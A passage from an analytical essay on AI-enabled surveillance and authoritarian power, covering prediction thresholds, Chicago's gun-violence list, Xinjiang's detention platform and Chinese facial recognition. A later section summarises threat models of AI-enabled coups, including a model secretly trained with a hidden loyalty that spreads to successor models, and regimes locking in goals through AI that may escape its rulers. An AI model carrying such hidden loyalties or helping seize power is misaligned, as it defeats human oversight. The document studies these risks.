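Two tests are independent if, among harmless people, those who fail the first are no more likely than the rest to fail the second. Real tests are seldom independent, because whatever makes a harmless person fail one test often makes them fail others. A crime novelist who looks up poisons online, for example, may also buy books about them and email a toxicologist. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli military system for identifying militants in Gaza. It reportedly treated frequent changes of phone and address as suspicious, but civilians fleeing a war also change both.

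Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, discusses "naive Bayesian" classifiers, which combine pieces of evidence as though they were independent. These classifiers tend to rank cases in the right order, but their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1. If such a model gives one person a 95 per cent chance of being dangerous and another 60 per cent, the first may well be more likely to be dangerous, but the true probability for that person could be far below 60 per cent.

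A human check can add new information, for instance if an officer visits the person, but it adds little if the officer only glances at the screen. Sania and colleagues cite reports that Lavender's analysts spent 20 seconds on each target and checked only whether the person was male.

### Where to set the threshold

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't settle what to do about someone. Suppose an official thinks that a person has a probability p of causing harm. Acting against an innocent person costs C1, and failing to act against a real threat costs C2. If the official acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1, because acting is a mistake only if the person is innocent. If the official does nothing, the expected cost is p × C2. Acting is therefore better when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

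p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the official should act when harm is more likely than not. If missing a threat is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and the risk posed by each person flagged by the first test is just below that. If missing a threat is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, and the official should act against all 10,098 people flagged, 9,999 of whom are harmless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasons in a similar way about detaining innocent people to avert a catastrophe.

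This version of the rule assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If acting works only one time in ten, the official should put a tenth of C2 into the formula, and the threshold rises. The damage from a false alarm also depends on what the official does. A probability that justifies a friendly visit may be far too low to justify detention, so the two need different thresholds.

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. Elkan warns against measuring different losses from different baselines. An agency would make this mistake if it counted every victim of a missed attack but, for a false alarm, only its own staff's wasted hours. It would leave out the harm to the innocent person's job, reputation and liberty, and so set the threshold too low. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) points out that in fields including criminal justice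 the right threshold is uncertain, yet people often treat it as fixed and known.

### Chicago's list

In 2013 the Chicago police and the Illinois Institute of Technology tried to predict who would be caught up in gun violence. The first version of their model, for the Strategic Subjects List, estimated the risk that someone with an arrest record would become a victim, not the risk that they would kill someone. It used only two facts about each person: how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims, and how many such victims were one step further away, arrested with someone who had been arrested with that person. The model covered the previous five years and gave recent links more weight.

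Some people's estimated risk was thousands of times that of the general public. The developers capped these scores at "500+" because the extreme values probably reflected the shape of the fitted curve more than real danger. After reviewing the scores, the police put 426 people on the list.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Chicago had 405 homicides in the following year, and three of the victims were on the list. This meant that 0.7 per cent of the people listed were killed, about twice the rate for other arrestees with links to a homicide victim and more than 200 times the rate for residents with no criminal record. The predictions were still poor for practical purposes, because 423 of the 426 people listed were not killed, and protecting everyone on the list perfectly would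 have prevented less than 1 per cent of the city's homicides.

The police would not choose at random whom to list, so the researchers compared listed people with unlisted people who had similar scores and records. Being on the list made no significant difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month when the list was introduced, but the researchers found falls at least as large when they tested start dates in any of the previous six months, which suggests that the decline was already under way. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Individuals* page, part of a catalogue of policing studies, classes the evaluation as rigorous and the result as "no evidence of effect".

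The pilot was hardly a fair test of prevention, because the police did so little with the predictions. Commanders got almost no guidance, and in more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts just told officers to make contact with the people on it. The pilot can't show whether a better intervention would have saved some of them.

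The list did affect arrests. Saunders and colleagues estimate that listed people were 2.88 times as likely as similar people to be arrested for a shooting, though this estimate rests on only nine arrests. The police explained that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. This is a clear case of function creep, because the list was meant to identify likely victims.

### How arrests feed back into predictions

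Using predictions to decide whom to investigate can distort the data behind the next predictions. Imagine two districts with the same amount of drug dealing and ten patrols between them. Last year, by chance, police made 60 drug arrests in the first and 40 in the second. A program therefore assigns six patrols to the first district and four to the second. If each patrol makes ten arrests, the new totals are again 60 and 40, and the program seems to have been right. If the program instead assigns all ten patrols to the first district because it had the most arrests, the totals become 100 and zero.

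Researchers have found this problem in more realistic models. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a commercial program's published method to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The program would have sent officers mostly to areas where police had already recorded a lot of drug crime, although survey-based estimates suggested drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically that a program trained only on crimes its own patrols discover can end up sending nearly all patrols to one district, even if crime there is only slightly higher. Giving less weight to crimes found where the program expected them corrects the problem in their model. Crimes that the public reports distort the predictions less, because victims may call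 the police whether or not a patrol is nearby.

The Chicago pilot offers partial evidence of such a loop. Officers were about 50 per cent more likely to record a stop or conversation with people on the list than with similar people, although they may just have been keeping better records. People on the list were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall, and the first model used only arrests, so the extra contact would not by itself have raised their scores.

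Feedback can also make a system look more accurate than it is. The list's developers later reported that 29 per cent of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved model were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The closest comparable figure for the first version is 6.8 per cent, the share of listed people who were shot or arrested for a shooting within 12 months. The improvement looks substantial even allowing for the longer period, but if the later figure also includes arrests, and police were still taking suspects from the list, some of the apparent accuracy came from police using the list to decide whom to arrest.

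### Whether rulers can escape the trade-off

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that authoritarian rulers cannot avoid these errors either, a problem they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the threshold is low, police punish many harmless people, who become resentful and learn that obedience won't protect them. If it is high, real opponents organise unnoticed. Having people check every alert would avoid some mistakes, but the alerts would pile up and the ruler would lose the speed that made AI attractive.

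They think the dilemma will persist however good AI becomes. Opponents are rare, so false alarms will always outnumber real ones. People also adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on last month's behaviour goes out of date. Finally, officials distort the data by hiding bad news or, when their superiors want vigilance, by exaggerating threats.

According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, governments therefore swing between strictness and sudden relaxation, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's abrupt retreat from its zero-covid rules in December 2022, after nationwide protests. The example doesn't fit very closely, because the economy was also under strain and the rules were mainly meant to find infected people, not future dissidents. The authorities also detained some of the protesters even while relaxing the rules, which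 suggests they could still find individuals when they wanted to.

The argument from rarity is also weaker than it sounds, because the number of false alarms depends on the system's error rate. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change "this arithmetic of rare events". Their example is a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of them real threats, raising about 10,000 false alarms. But a system that wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000 would raise about ten. Raising an imperfect system's threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed threats, while a better model can reduce both. Whether anyone can predict human intentions that well is an empirical question.

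Adaptation is a more serious obstacle, though evasion can give people away. A woman who leaves her phone at home is conspicuous if all her neighbours carry theirs, but much less so once many people leave theirs behind.

A ruler can also target known protesters instead of searching the whole population. Sania and colleagues describe the Moscow metro's face-recognition system, Sfera, and how people who had joined past protests reported being arrested before major holidays, when no protest had yet begun. This form of preventive control doesn't require software that can spot an unknown dissident among millions, because the base rate of future protesters is presumably much higher among people who have already protested.

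The dilemma arises only for a ruler who minds punishing harmless people. In the threshold rule, C1 is the weight the decision-maker gives to a false alarm. If the ruler sets C1 near zero, the threshold is also near zero.

### Xinjiang's platform

The Chinese government came close to this in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. From late 2016 it detained as many as a million people in what it called education and training centres. Officials chose many of them using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, built by a state-owned military contractor. The platform combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, vehicles, parcel deliveries and home visits, and sends officials instructions to investigate people.

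For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a security company reverse engineered the phone app that officials use with the platform. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention and 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Officials were to look out for people who used more electricity than normal, didn't socialise with their neighbours or often avoided using the front door.

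Much of this software seems to have been quite simple. For example, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, the platform prompted an official to investigate. The central system remains largely hidden, so it may use more advanced methods, but Sania and colleagues also conclude that simple rules, not machine-learned predictions, determined detentions. AI helped to collect the data, for instance by recognising faces, but who was detained depended on what the government had decided was suspicious.

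Secret bulletins obtained by ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, show how low the threshold was. In one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the breakdown:

- 15,683 people (64 per cent) went to the camps;
- 706 (3 per cent) were criminally detained;
- 2,096 went under "preventative surveillance";
- 5,508 could not be detained for the time being.

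Officials did not detain some people because they couldn't find them, or because someone else was using a dead person's identity card. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated, but an expert in authenticating such material told ICIJ that their format exactly matched that of other classified Chinese papers.

Officials sent people to camps without a trial, often because they could not rule out suspicion, so a detention doesn't confirm that the person was dangerous. These figures therefore don't show that the platform was right about two-thirds of the time. Its criteria were also weak. According to another bulletin, the platform had identified 1,869,100 Uyghur users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, of whom the government said 32 had joined terrorist organisations, or about one in 58,000. Without the rate among people who didn't use the app, nobody can tell whether using it was a sign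 of danger at all.

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. One woman was detained because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Others were detained for studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off their phones or being born after the 1980s. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, but didn't accuse even those people of committing or planning violence.

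This case offers good evidence that officials distort data. One official told Human Rights Watch that local quotas had led police to arrest drunkards, lazy people and neighbours who argued, and to accuse them of extremism, so the records exaggerated the danger. Later, officials were exhausted by the number of checks the platform required. They asked leading questions and filled in the harmless answers that would close a case, which concealed any real danger.

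None of this stopped the government from detaining people on a vast scale. When the camps filled up, it built more. It also found new uses for the platform's data, such as vetting applicants for police jobs and choosing politically reliable people for factory work. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst quoted by ICIJ, thinks the apparent randomness was deliberate, because people who don't know what will get them into trouble are afraid all the time. If the government's aim was to frighten and remake a whole people, it would hardly have seen detaining a harmless person as a mistake.

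The Chinese government said in 2019 that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the government controls information about violence there. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the predictions were good. A government that detains a large enough share of a population will probably catch some would-be attackers, even if it chooses badly whom to detain.

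Xinjiang suggests that false positives don't always restrain rulers. False positives probably restrain a ruler more when they fall on people whose cooperation the ruler needs. China's zero-covid rules affected the whole country, while the camps in Xinjiang held a minority that the government already distrusted.

### Newer systems

AI has improved enormously since these systems were built, but there is little public evidence on how much better it has become at predicting who will turn violent. Sania and colleagues examined six systems in six countries and found much public information about testing for only two. One was Britain's live face-recognition vans, which look for people already wanted by the police and don't predict what anyone will do. The other, SlimmeCheck, was meant to predict welfare fraud in Amsterdam, which is much more common than terrorism. In trials it was more likely to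 wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens, and the city abandoned it after a series of bias audits. For Lavender, whose mistakes could be fatal, Sania and colleagues report an error rate of 10 per cent in identifying militants.

Reports of large improvements can also mislead. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a method that finds six future killers in a group of 100,000 people, where the old method found only one. Its makers could advertise a 500 per cent improvement, but police would still have to intervene with all 100,000 people to reach those six.

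Newer AI may help more with detecting plans that people have already written down. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of someone in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that human reviewers had banned the account but had not told the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for doing so. In February 2026, eight months after the account was flagged, its owner killed eight people, most of them at a school (DW, 2026).

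OpenAI has since changed its rules and says it would have reported the messages to the police under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). The change seems reasonable after such a loss, but one missed killer isn't enough evidence to decide where the threshold should be. A service with 100 million users that wrongly reported one in 10,000 of them would send the police the names of 10,000 harmless people.

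## How surveillance can concentrate power and protect it from challenge

Rulers already know the names of many people who threaten their power, such as rival politicians, journalists, generals and protest organisers. Surveillance can therefore be very useful against political opponents even if it would be hopeless at finding an unknown lone attacker.

Someone seeking unaccountable power must first get past the soldiers, courts and voters who could stop them, then keep those groups from regaining their strength. The regime must also survive bad harvests, lost wars and the ruler's own death. So far, surveillance has mostly helped rulers keep power rather than gain it. The Stasi, for example, served a party that the Soviet Union had already put in charge. Future AI could help more with gaining power, by doing work that a would-be ruler now needs other people to do.

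### Finding opponents before they can organise

In Kuran's example of ten citizens, an uprising begins when one person joins a single open protester. If police had arrested that protester the day before, the eight people who eventually join would have stayed at home. A ruler may be able to prevent a large protest by finding and arresting very few people. This works only if protests depend on a few people who go first, if police can tell who they are, and if arresting them doesn't anger others into taking their place.

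The political scientist Xu Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), considers rulers who can't tell radical opponents from moderates who are only mildly dissatisfied. They have to buy off everybody, for instance with pensions and clinics, so that the moderates stay at home and the radicals have no crowd to lead. Once surveillance reveals who the radicals are, jailing them is cheaper. The ruler can then spend less on everyone else, so even citizens who never protest end up worse off.

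Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system. Its first phase combined population databases, internet monitoring and identity checks in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005 and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in counties with and without a finished system, so fixed differences between the counties do not affect the comparison.

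Counties with the system went on to spend 11.6 per cent more than the others on police, prosecutors and courts. A second method, which allows for each county's spending in the previous year, gives 3.6 per cent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The extra money didn't pay for the system itself, which the central government mostly funded. It may have paid for some ordinary crime-fighting, so Xu also looked at political prisoners.

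For this, Xu used the second phase, which added street cameras in three waves between 2008 and 2012, and a US congressional commission's list of 4,531 political detentions. Counties with the cameras detained about 0.1 more people a year than the others, or one extra prisoner for every ten counties. That is a large relative increase, because the average was only 0.13. The increase remained when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, but it had disappeared by 2017. Police may have already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or people may have learned to hide. The data can't show which.

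The evidence that rulers then spend less on everyone else is weaker. After the first phase, annual welfare spending in counties with the system was about 31 million yuan lower than it would otherwise have been, while security spending was about 29 million yuan higher. These counties may simply have moved money from welfare to the police. Xu replies that welfare, education and farming together lost about 60 per cent more than security gained, but the welfare estimate is too imprecise to rule out a simple transfer (the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 54 million yuan). After the second phase, counties with cameras had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected but no clear shortfall in welfare centres or school pupils.

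### Facial recognition and local unrest

Xu's first phase involved little that people would now call AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial-recognition software. Local police bought more of this software after unrest. About 18 extra events in one quarter led to roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next.

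It is hard to measure whether the software works because places with more unrest buy more of it. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather but isn't affected by what police buy. They had a program select the combinations of weather conditions, such as thunder and poor visibility, that best predicted local unrest, taking account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where police already had more facial recognition.

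A one standard deviation increase in past police purchases of facial recognition cut the effect of the weather on protests by a quarter, and buying cameras as well cut it by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect places with better-run governments having fewer protests.

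These findings are the best available evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government prevent unrest, but they are not very precise. In the simplest analysis, the reduction of a quarter narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, though it meets that standard when the researchers control for population. The reduction is also in unrest that depends on the weather, which probably involves people who were unsure about protesting, since determined protesters may not care about rain. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

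They also found that within two years of a first police contract following local unrest, a firm had produced about 49 per cent more software than would otherwise be expected, including products for ordinary businesses. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys surveillance tools because it fears protest can therefore help to fund better technology and make it easier for others to buy.

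### Protests that surveillance didn't prevent

In October 2022, banners attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. The next month, crowds in several cities protested against covid lockdowns. Many people held up blank sheets of paper to show dissent without writing anything forbidden. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a system tuned to identify individuals worked poorly against mass protests over a shared grievance. Kuran's model suggests this was because nearly three years of lockdowns had probably made many people willing to protest first, so arresting a few of them would have achieved little.

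The protests may have helped to get covid rules relaxed that December, but they didn't threaten the government's hold on power for long. Surveillance is also useful after a protest, because police can use it to identify people they couldn't safely arrest in a crowd and find them at home.

In Iran, cameras meant to enforce the dress code did even less to keep people off the streets. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest demonstrations since 1979. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. It would hardly have needed such force if surveillance had been enough to control the population. The outcome depended on whether armed men would fire on crowds, and the use of foreign fighters may mean that the government doubted its own forces would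 do so.

Neither case shows how many protests surveillance prevented, since nobody can count protests that never happened. The Chinese and Iranian systems were also better at recognising people than at reading what millions of them were saying to each other. Software that could follow private conversations across a country might let a government detect widespread anger weeks before crowds formed. The government could then arrest more people in advance or give way early on the issue causing the anger. Even with such warning, Iran's rulers would not have had enough prison space to hold millions of protesters.

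### Choosing whom to punish

A government that keeps records on everyone can also choose whom to punish and then search for an offence. Nearly everyone has made a mistake on a tax form, built something without a permit or shared a file illegally. Officials can prosecute a rival for a real offence while ignoring the same offence by their friends. This method depends on laws broad enough to catch almost anyone, prosecutors who take instructions from politicians, and judges who don't ask why this person is in court and others aren't. It requires no prediction, so the false alarms that hamper a search for unknown attackers hardly matter.

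Governments can also punish opponents without going through the courts. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and circulated them among officials in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Xu cites research by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues that found that the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by about 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. These average effects are modest, but they cover a very large number of people, and the only technology involved was a searchable list.

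The red health codes in Henan in 2022 worked in a similar way. A corruption scandal had set off a run on several rural banks, and customers who couldn't withdraw their savings were planning to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, when their codes turned red. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people with a red code had no workable way to appeal. Officials needed only to know who the depositors were and to be able to turn their codes red.

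The misuse of the codes was too obvious to stay hidden, however, and depositors compared notes online. Within weeks, Zhengzhou's disciplinary commission announced that officials had wrongly given red codes to 1,317 depositors. It punished five officials. In July depositors gathered in the city anyway, where men in plain clothes beat them, and the authorities then started repaying some of the money. The central government could evidently discipline local officials who misused the system, but nobody outside the Communist Party could have disciplined the central government for doing the same thing.

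### Watching officials and soldiers

The main danger to most dictators comes from insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth. If surveillance prevented coups, it would probably protect rulers more than any system for controlling protests.

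Coup plotters have to find out who else would join them, and anyone they talk to might report them. Surveillance makes these conversations more dangerous. A few hundred senior officers are also easier to watch closely than a whole population, and plotters are presumably more common among them. Xu suggests that if digital surveillance lets police arrest organisers early, the government will also rely less on the army to put down mass protests, and the army will have fewer chances to take over. Xu leaves this for future research, and neither his study nor that of Beraja and colleagues measures the risk of a coup.

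This mechanism depends on the loyalty of whoever runs the surveillance. A security chief who knows every general's secrets may also know the ruler's. Xu argues that one reason for dictators to prefer software to human agents is that a large secret police force has many members who could turn on the ruler. But someone still has to operate the software, and if there are fewer operators, each may have more power. Acting on mistaken suspicions can also weaken a country's defenses. Stalin's purge of suspected traitors in 1937 and 1938 removed many of the Soviet Union's most experienced officers a few years before Germany invaded.

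### Needing fewer people who might refuse

A ruler's orders have no effect unless people carry them out. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days. There are fewer chances for this kind of refusal when a ruler needs fewer people to carry out orders.

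Current technology has reduced the number of people needed for surveillance and policing only slightly, if at all. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Xu, however, found that spending on police and courts rose as surveillance improved, which makes sense if computers find more suspects and officers still have to arrest them. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe Chinese surveillance as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations, which need a great many people.

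Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a much larger change in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and that this has been one of the strongest protections against tyranny. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a small group might do without them. The report describes three dangers:

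- A head of state could openly insist on AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Military robots, for example, might obey the president even when his orders were illegal.
- Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them. If other models helped to build its successors, the hidden loyalty might spread to those as well.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

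In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Davidson distinguishes three ways a takeover could happen. Plotters could take control of an existing army, a private group could build its own automated forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Surveillance could help plotters identify the people most likely to resist, but the main danger in these scenarios comes from AI that replaces those people.

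The argument rests on three demanding assumptions: that AI could do military and administrative work with very little human help, that governments would adopt it widely, and that a few people could control it without others finding out or being able to intervene. Armies still need people to supply and repair their machines, so a group that controlled only the software might lack the people it needed. Automation also doesn't have to remove the possibility of refusal, since engineers could design military AI to reject illegal orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend designing AI to obey the law and refuse to assist with coups. The risk therefore depends largely on who decides which orders the machines will follow, and on whether anyone else can check.

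### Whether a regime could last indefinitely

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan discusses how regimes end. He applies "totalitarian" to governments like those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao, which used terror to remake how people lived and thought. Ordinary authoritarian governments mainly want obedience, and Caplan notes that they have often lasted much longer.

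Totalitarian regimes didn't usually fall because their people rebelled. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, even though their policies starved millions. Their successors relaxed the system when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that these regimes changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job instead of choosing Gorbachev.

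According to Caplan, reformers kept appearing partly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can try to keep future leaders from developing such doubts by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Regimes would no longer face this dilemma if no free countries were left, so Caplan considers world government the greatest political danger.

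Caplan doesn't expect better surveillance of citizens to make totalitarian regimes last longer. Such regimes were already stable while their leaders remained committed, and after Stalin the Soviet Union could keep its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat came from secret sceptics inside the party, whom Caplan thinks cameras would do little to expose. He worries more about brain scans that could reveal officials' private doubts, genetic selection for obedience, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive for centuries.

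Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years, and last for at least another 1,000, at 5 per cent. He also gave estimates for particular conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
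| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that these are guesses, but they show how much his argument depends on world government. If the last two rows covered every possibility, an overall figure of 5 per cent would imply about a one-in-five chance of a world government.

AI weakens but doesn't refute Caplan's case against the importance of surveillance. A language model can read everything an official has ever written and look for signs of doubt, which a camera cannot. But officials who know this will write what the leader wants to read. Some future reformers may also have no doubts to detect yet, since an official might become a sceptic only after taking office and learning how badly the country is run.

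More radically, the regime might no longer need human successors. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve a detailed record of an institution's goals and pursue them for millions of years. Copies of the system could check one another for changes, so the goals wouldn't fade as they do when one generation of leaders replaces another. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody inside it can change. The argument assumes that engineers can give AI stable goals. If they can't, a dictator who entrusts the regime to AI may lose power to it.

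Caplan also considered whether one country could use a technological breakthrough to conquer the rest, a scenario Bostrom had suggested to him. He thought it very unlikely, because modern communications would stop the country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take sole access to advanced AI more seriously, because AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a very large advantage. Caplan's objection would still hold if rivals could copy or steal the technology quickly.

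### Hiding abuse from courts and voters

In a democracy, courts and elections can check a government that abuses surveillance, but secrecy weakens both. People can't sue over spying they don't know about, and voters can't punish it. Secrecy stops protecting the government if someone leaks the information or a later government opens the files, so it works best when few people know about the spying and the evidence is easy to destroy.

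Poland offers a partial test of whether surveillance can protect a government from challenge. In 2019, Krzysztof Brejza ran the main opposition party's parliamentary campaign. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later found that someone had hacked his phone 33 times that year with Pegasus, spyware sold to governments. State television had broadcast doctored versions of messages taken from the phone. The ruling party won the election, though nobody can show that the hacking decided the result. Secrecy protected the abuse for years, but it did not stop voters from removing the party in 2023. The new government then revealed that the Polish authorities had used Pegasus against 578 people.

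An unelected official can benefit from secrecy too. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, and kept files on the private lives of politicians. Richard Nixon wanted to replace him but was recorded in 1971 worrying that Hoover, if forced out, would bring him down too. After Hoover's death, a Senate inquiry exposed many of the bureau's abuses, and Congress limited future directors to a single ten-year term.

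Safeguards that exist only on paper, which Sania and colleagues call symbolic safeguards, can help hide abuse. Bernard (2026) reports in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* that these were more of a problem in the American and Israeli systems the team studied, while the Chinese and Russian systems were more often used for preemptive arrests and control of information. In four of the six cases, an earlier security crisis had helped bring in the system.

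Power can also escape oversight when it is spread across several organisations. Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems run by armies and security services often had no formal oversight, but that fragmented ones made it hard to say who was responsible. A vendor can blame the police department that searched its database, the department can blame the officer, and the officer can blame the software. A person harmed by such a system may have nobody to hold to account.

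### Companies that hold the data

Private companies were involved from the start in four of the six systems, either alone or in partnership with governments. The companies often treat the details of how their systems work as trade secrets. Bernard reports that the researchers could find out more about the technology behind China's Xinjiang platform than about Flock's number-plate readers. Voters can dismiss a city council that buys such a system, but the council itself may be unable to learn how the system works.

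Companies can also use their data against the officials who are supposed to regulate them. In 2017 the New York Times revealed that the taxi firm Uber had for years used a program called Greyball in cities where it faced legal trouble. The program identified probable inspectors from clues such as their credit cards, their phones and how often they opened the app near government offices. The app then showed them imaginary cars or cancelled their rides, so they couldn't catch drivers breaking the rules. Uber then promised to stop using the program against regulators.

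Greyball was a fairly minor deception, but the method would work just as well on journalists investigating a company or politicians planning to break it up. A firm that runs a popular messaging service or AI assistant may know much more about these people than Uber knew about inspectors. Such a firm can't arrest anyone, and it depends on governments to enforce its contracts and let it operate. But governments also depend on companies for data and software, which gives a few firms some power to refuse government demands. If a government and the firms that hold its citizens' data protect each other, neither has much reason to expose what the other does.

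## The argument that preventing catastrophe requires universal surveillance

Because surveillance can increase a ruler's power, people would need a very strong reason to accept more of it. One proposed reason is that individuals may someday be able to kill millions of people, and that governments could stop them only by watching everyone. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) presents the best-known version of this argument.

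Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has invented one yet, which he attributes to luck, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, which helps to explain why only nine states have them. Bostrom imagines Szilard instead discovering a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

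Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder about the reason, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, society gives up glass and electricity, and the police rely on paid informants, constant raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

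The story is persuasive largely because even its optimistic ending includes intense surveillance, which comes too late to save the cities. The story is also less far-fetched than it sounds. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Bombs are hard to build because of the material they require, and this difficulty is a fact of nature that nobody arranged for our safety.

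### The premises

Bostrom's argument for surveillance can be set out in six steps:

1. Technology will keep developing.
2. At some point it may give individuals or small groups an easy way to devastate civilisation.
3. Among billions of people, at least a few would use it, even at the cost of their own lives.
4. Giving up technology, keeping discoveries secret, controlling materials, threatening punishment and changing people's motives would each fail against some technologies of this kind.
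5. The only general protection is therefore policing so effective that it stops almost anyone who begins to prepare such an attack.
6. A single country without such policing could endanger all the others, and some dangers come from states themselves, so general protection also requires strong global governance.

The vulnerable world hypothesis goes further than the second step. It states that if technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

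The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Suppose five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. More terrorists would get bombs, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a disease that killed billions, one successful group would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and Bostrom expects that civilisation would last only a few years.

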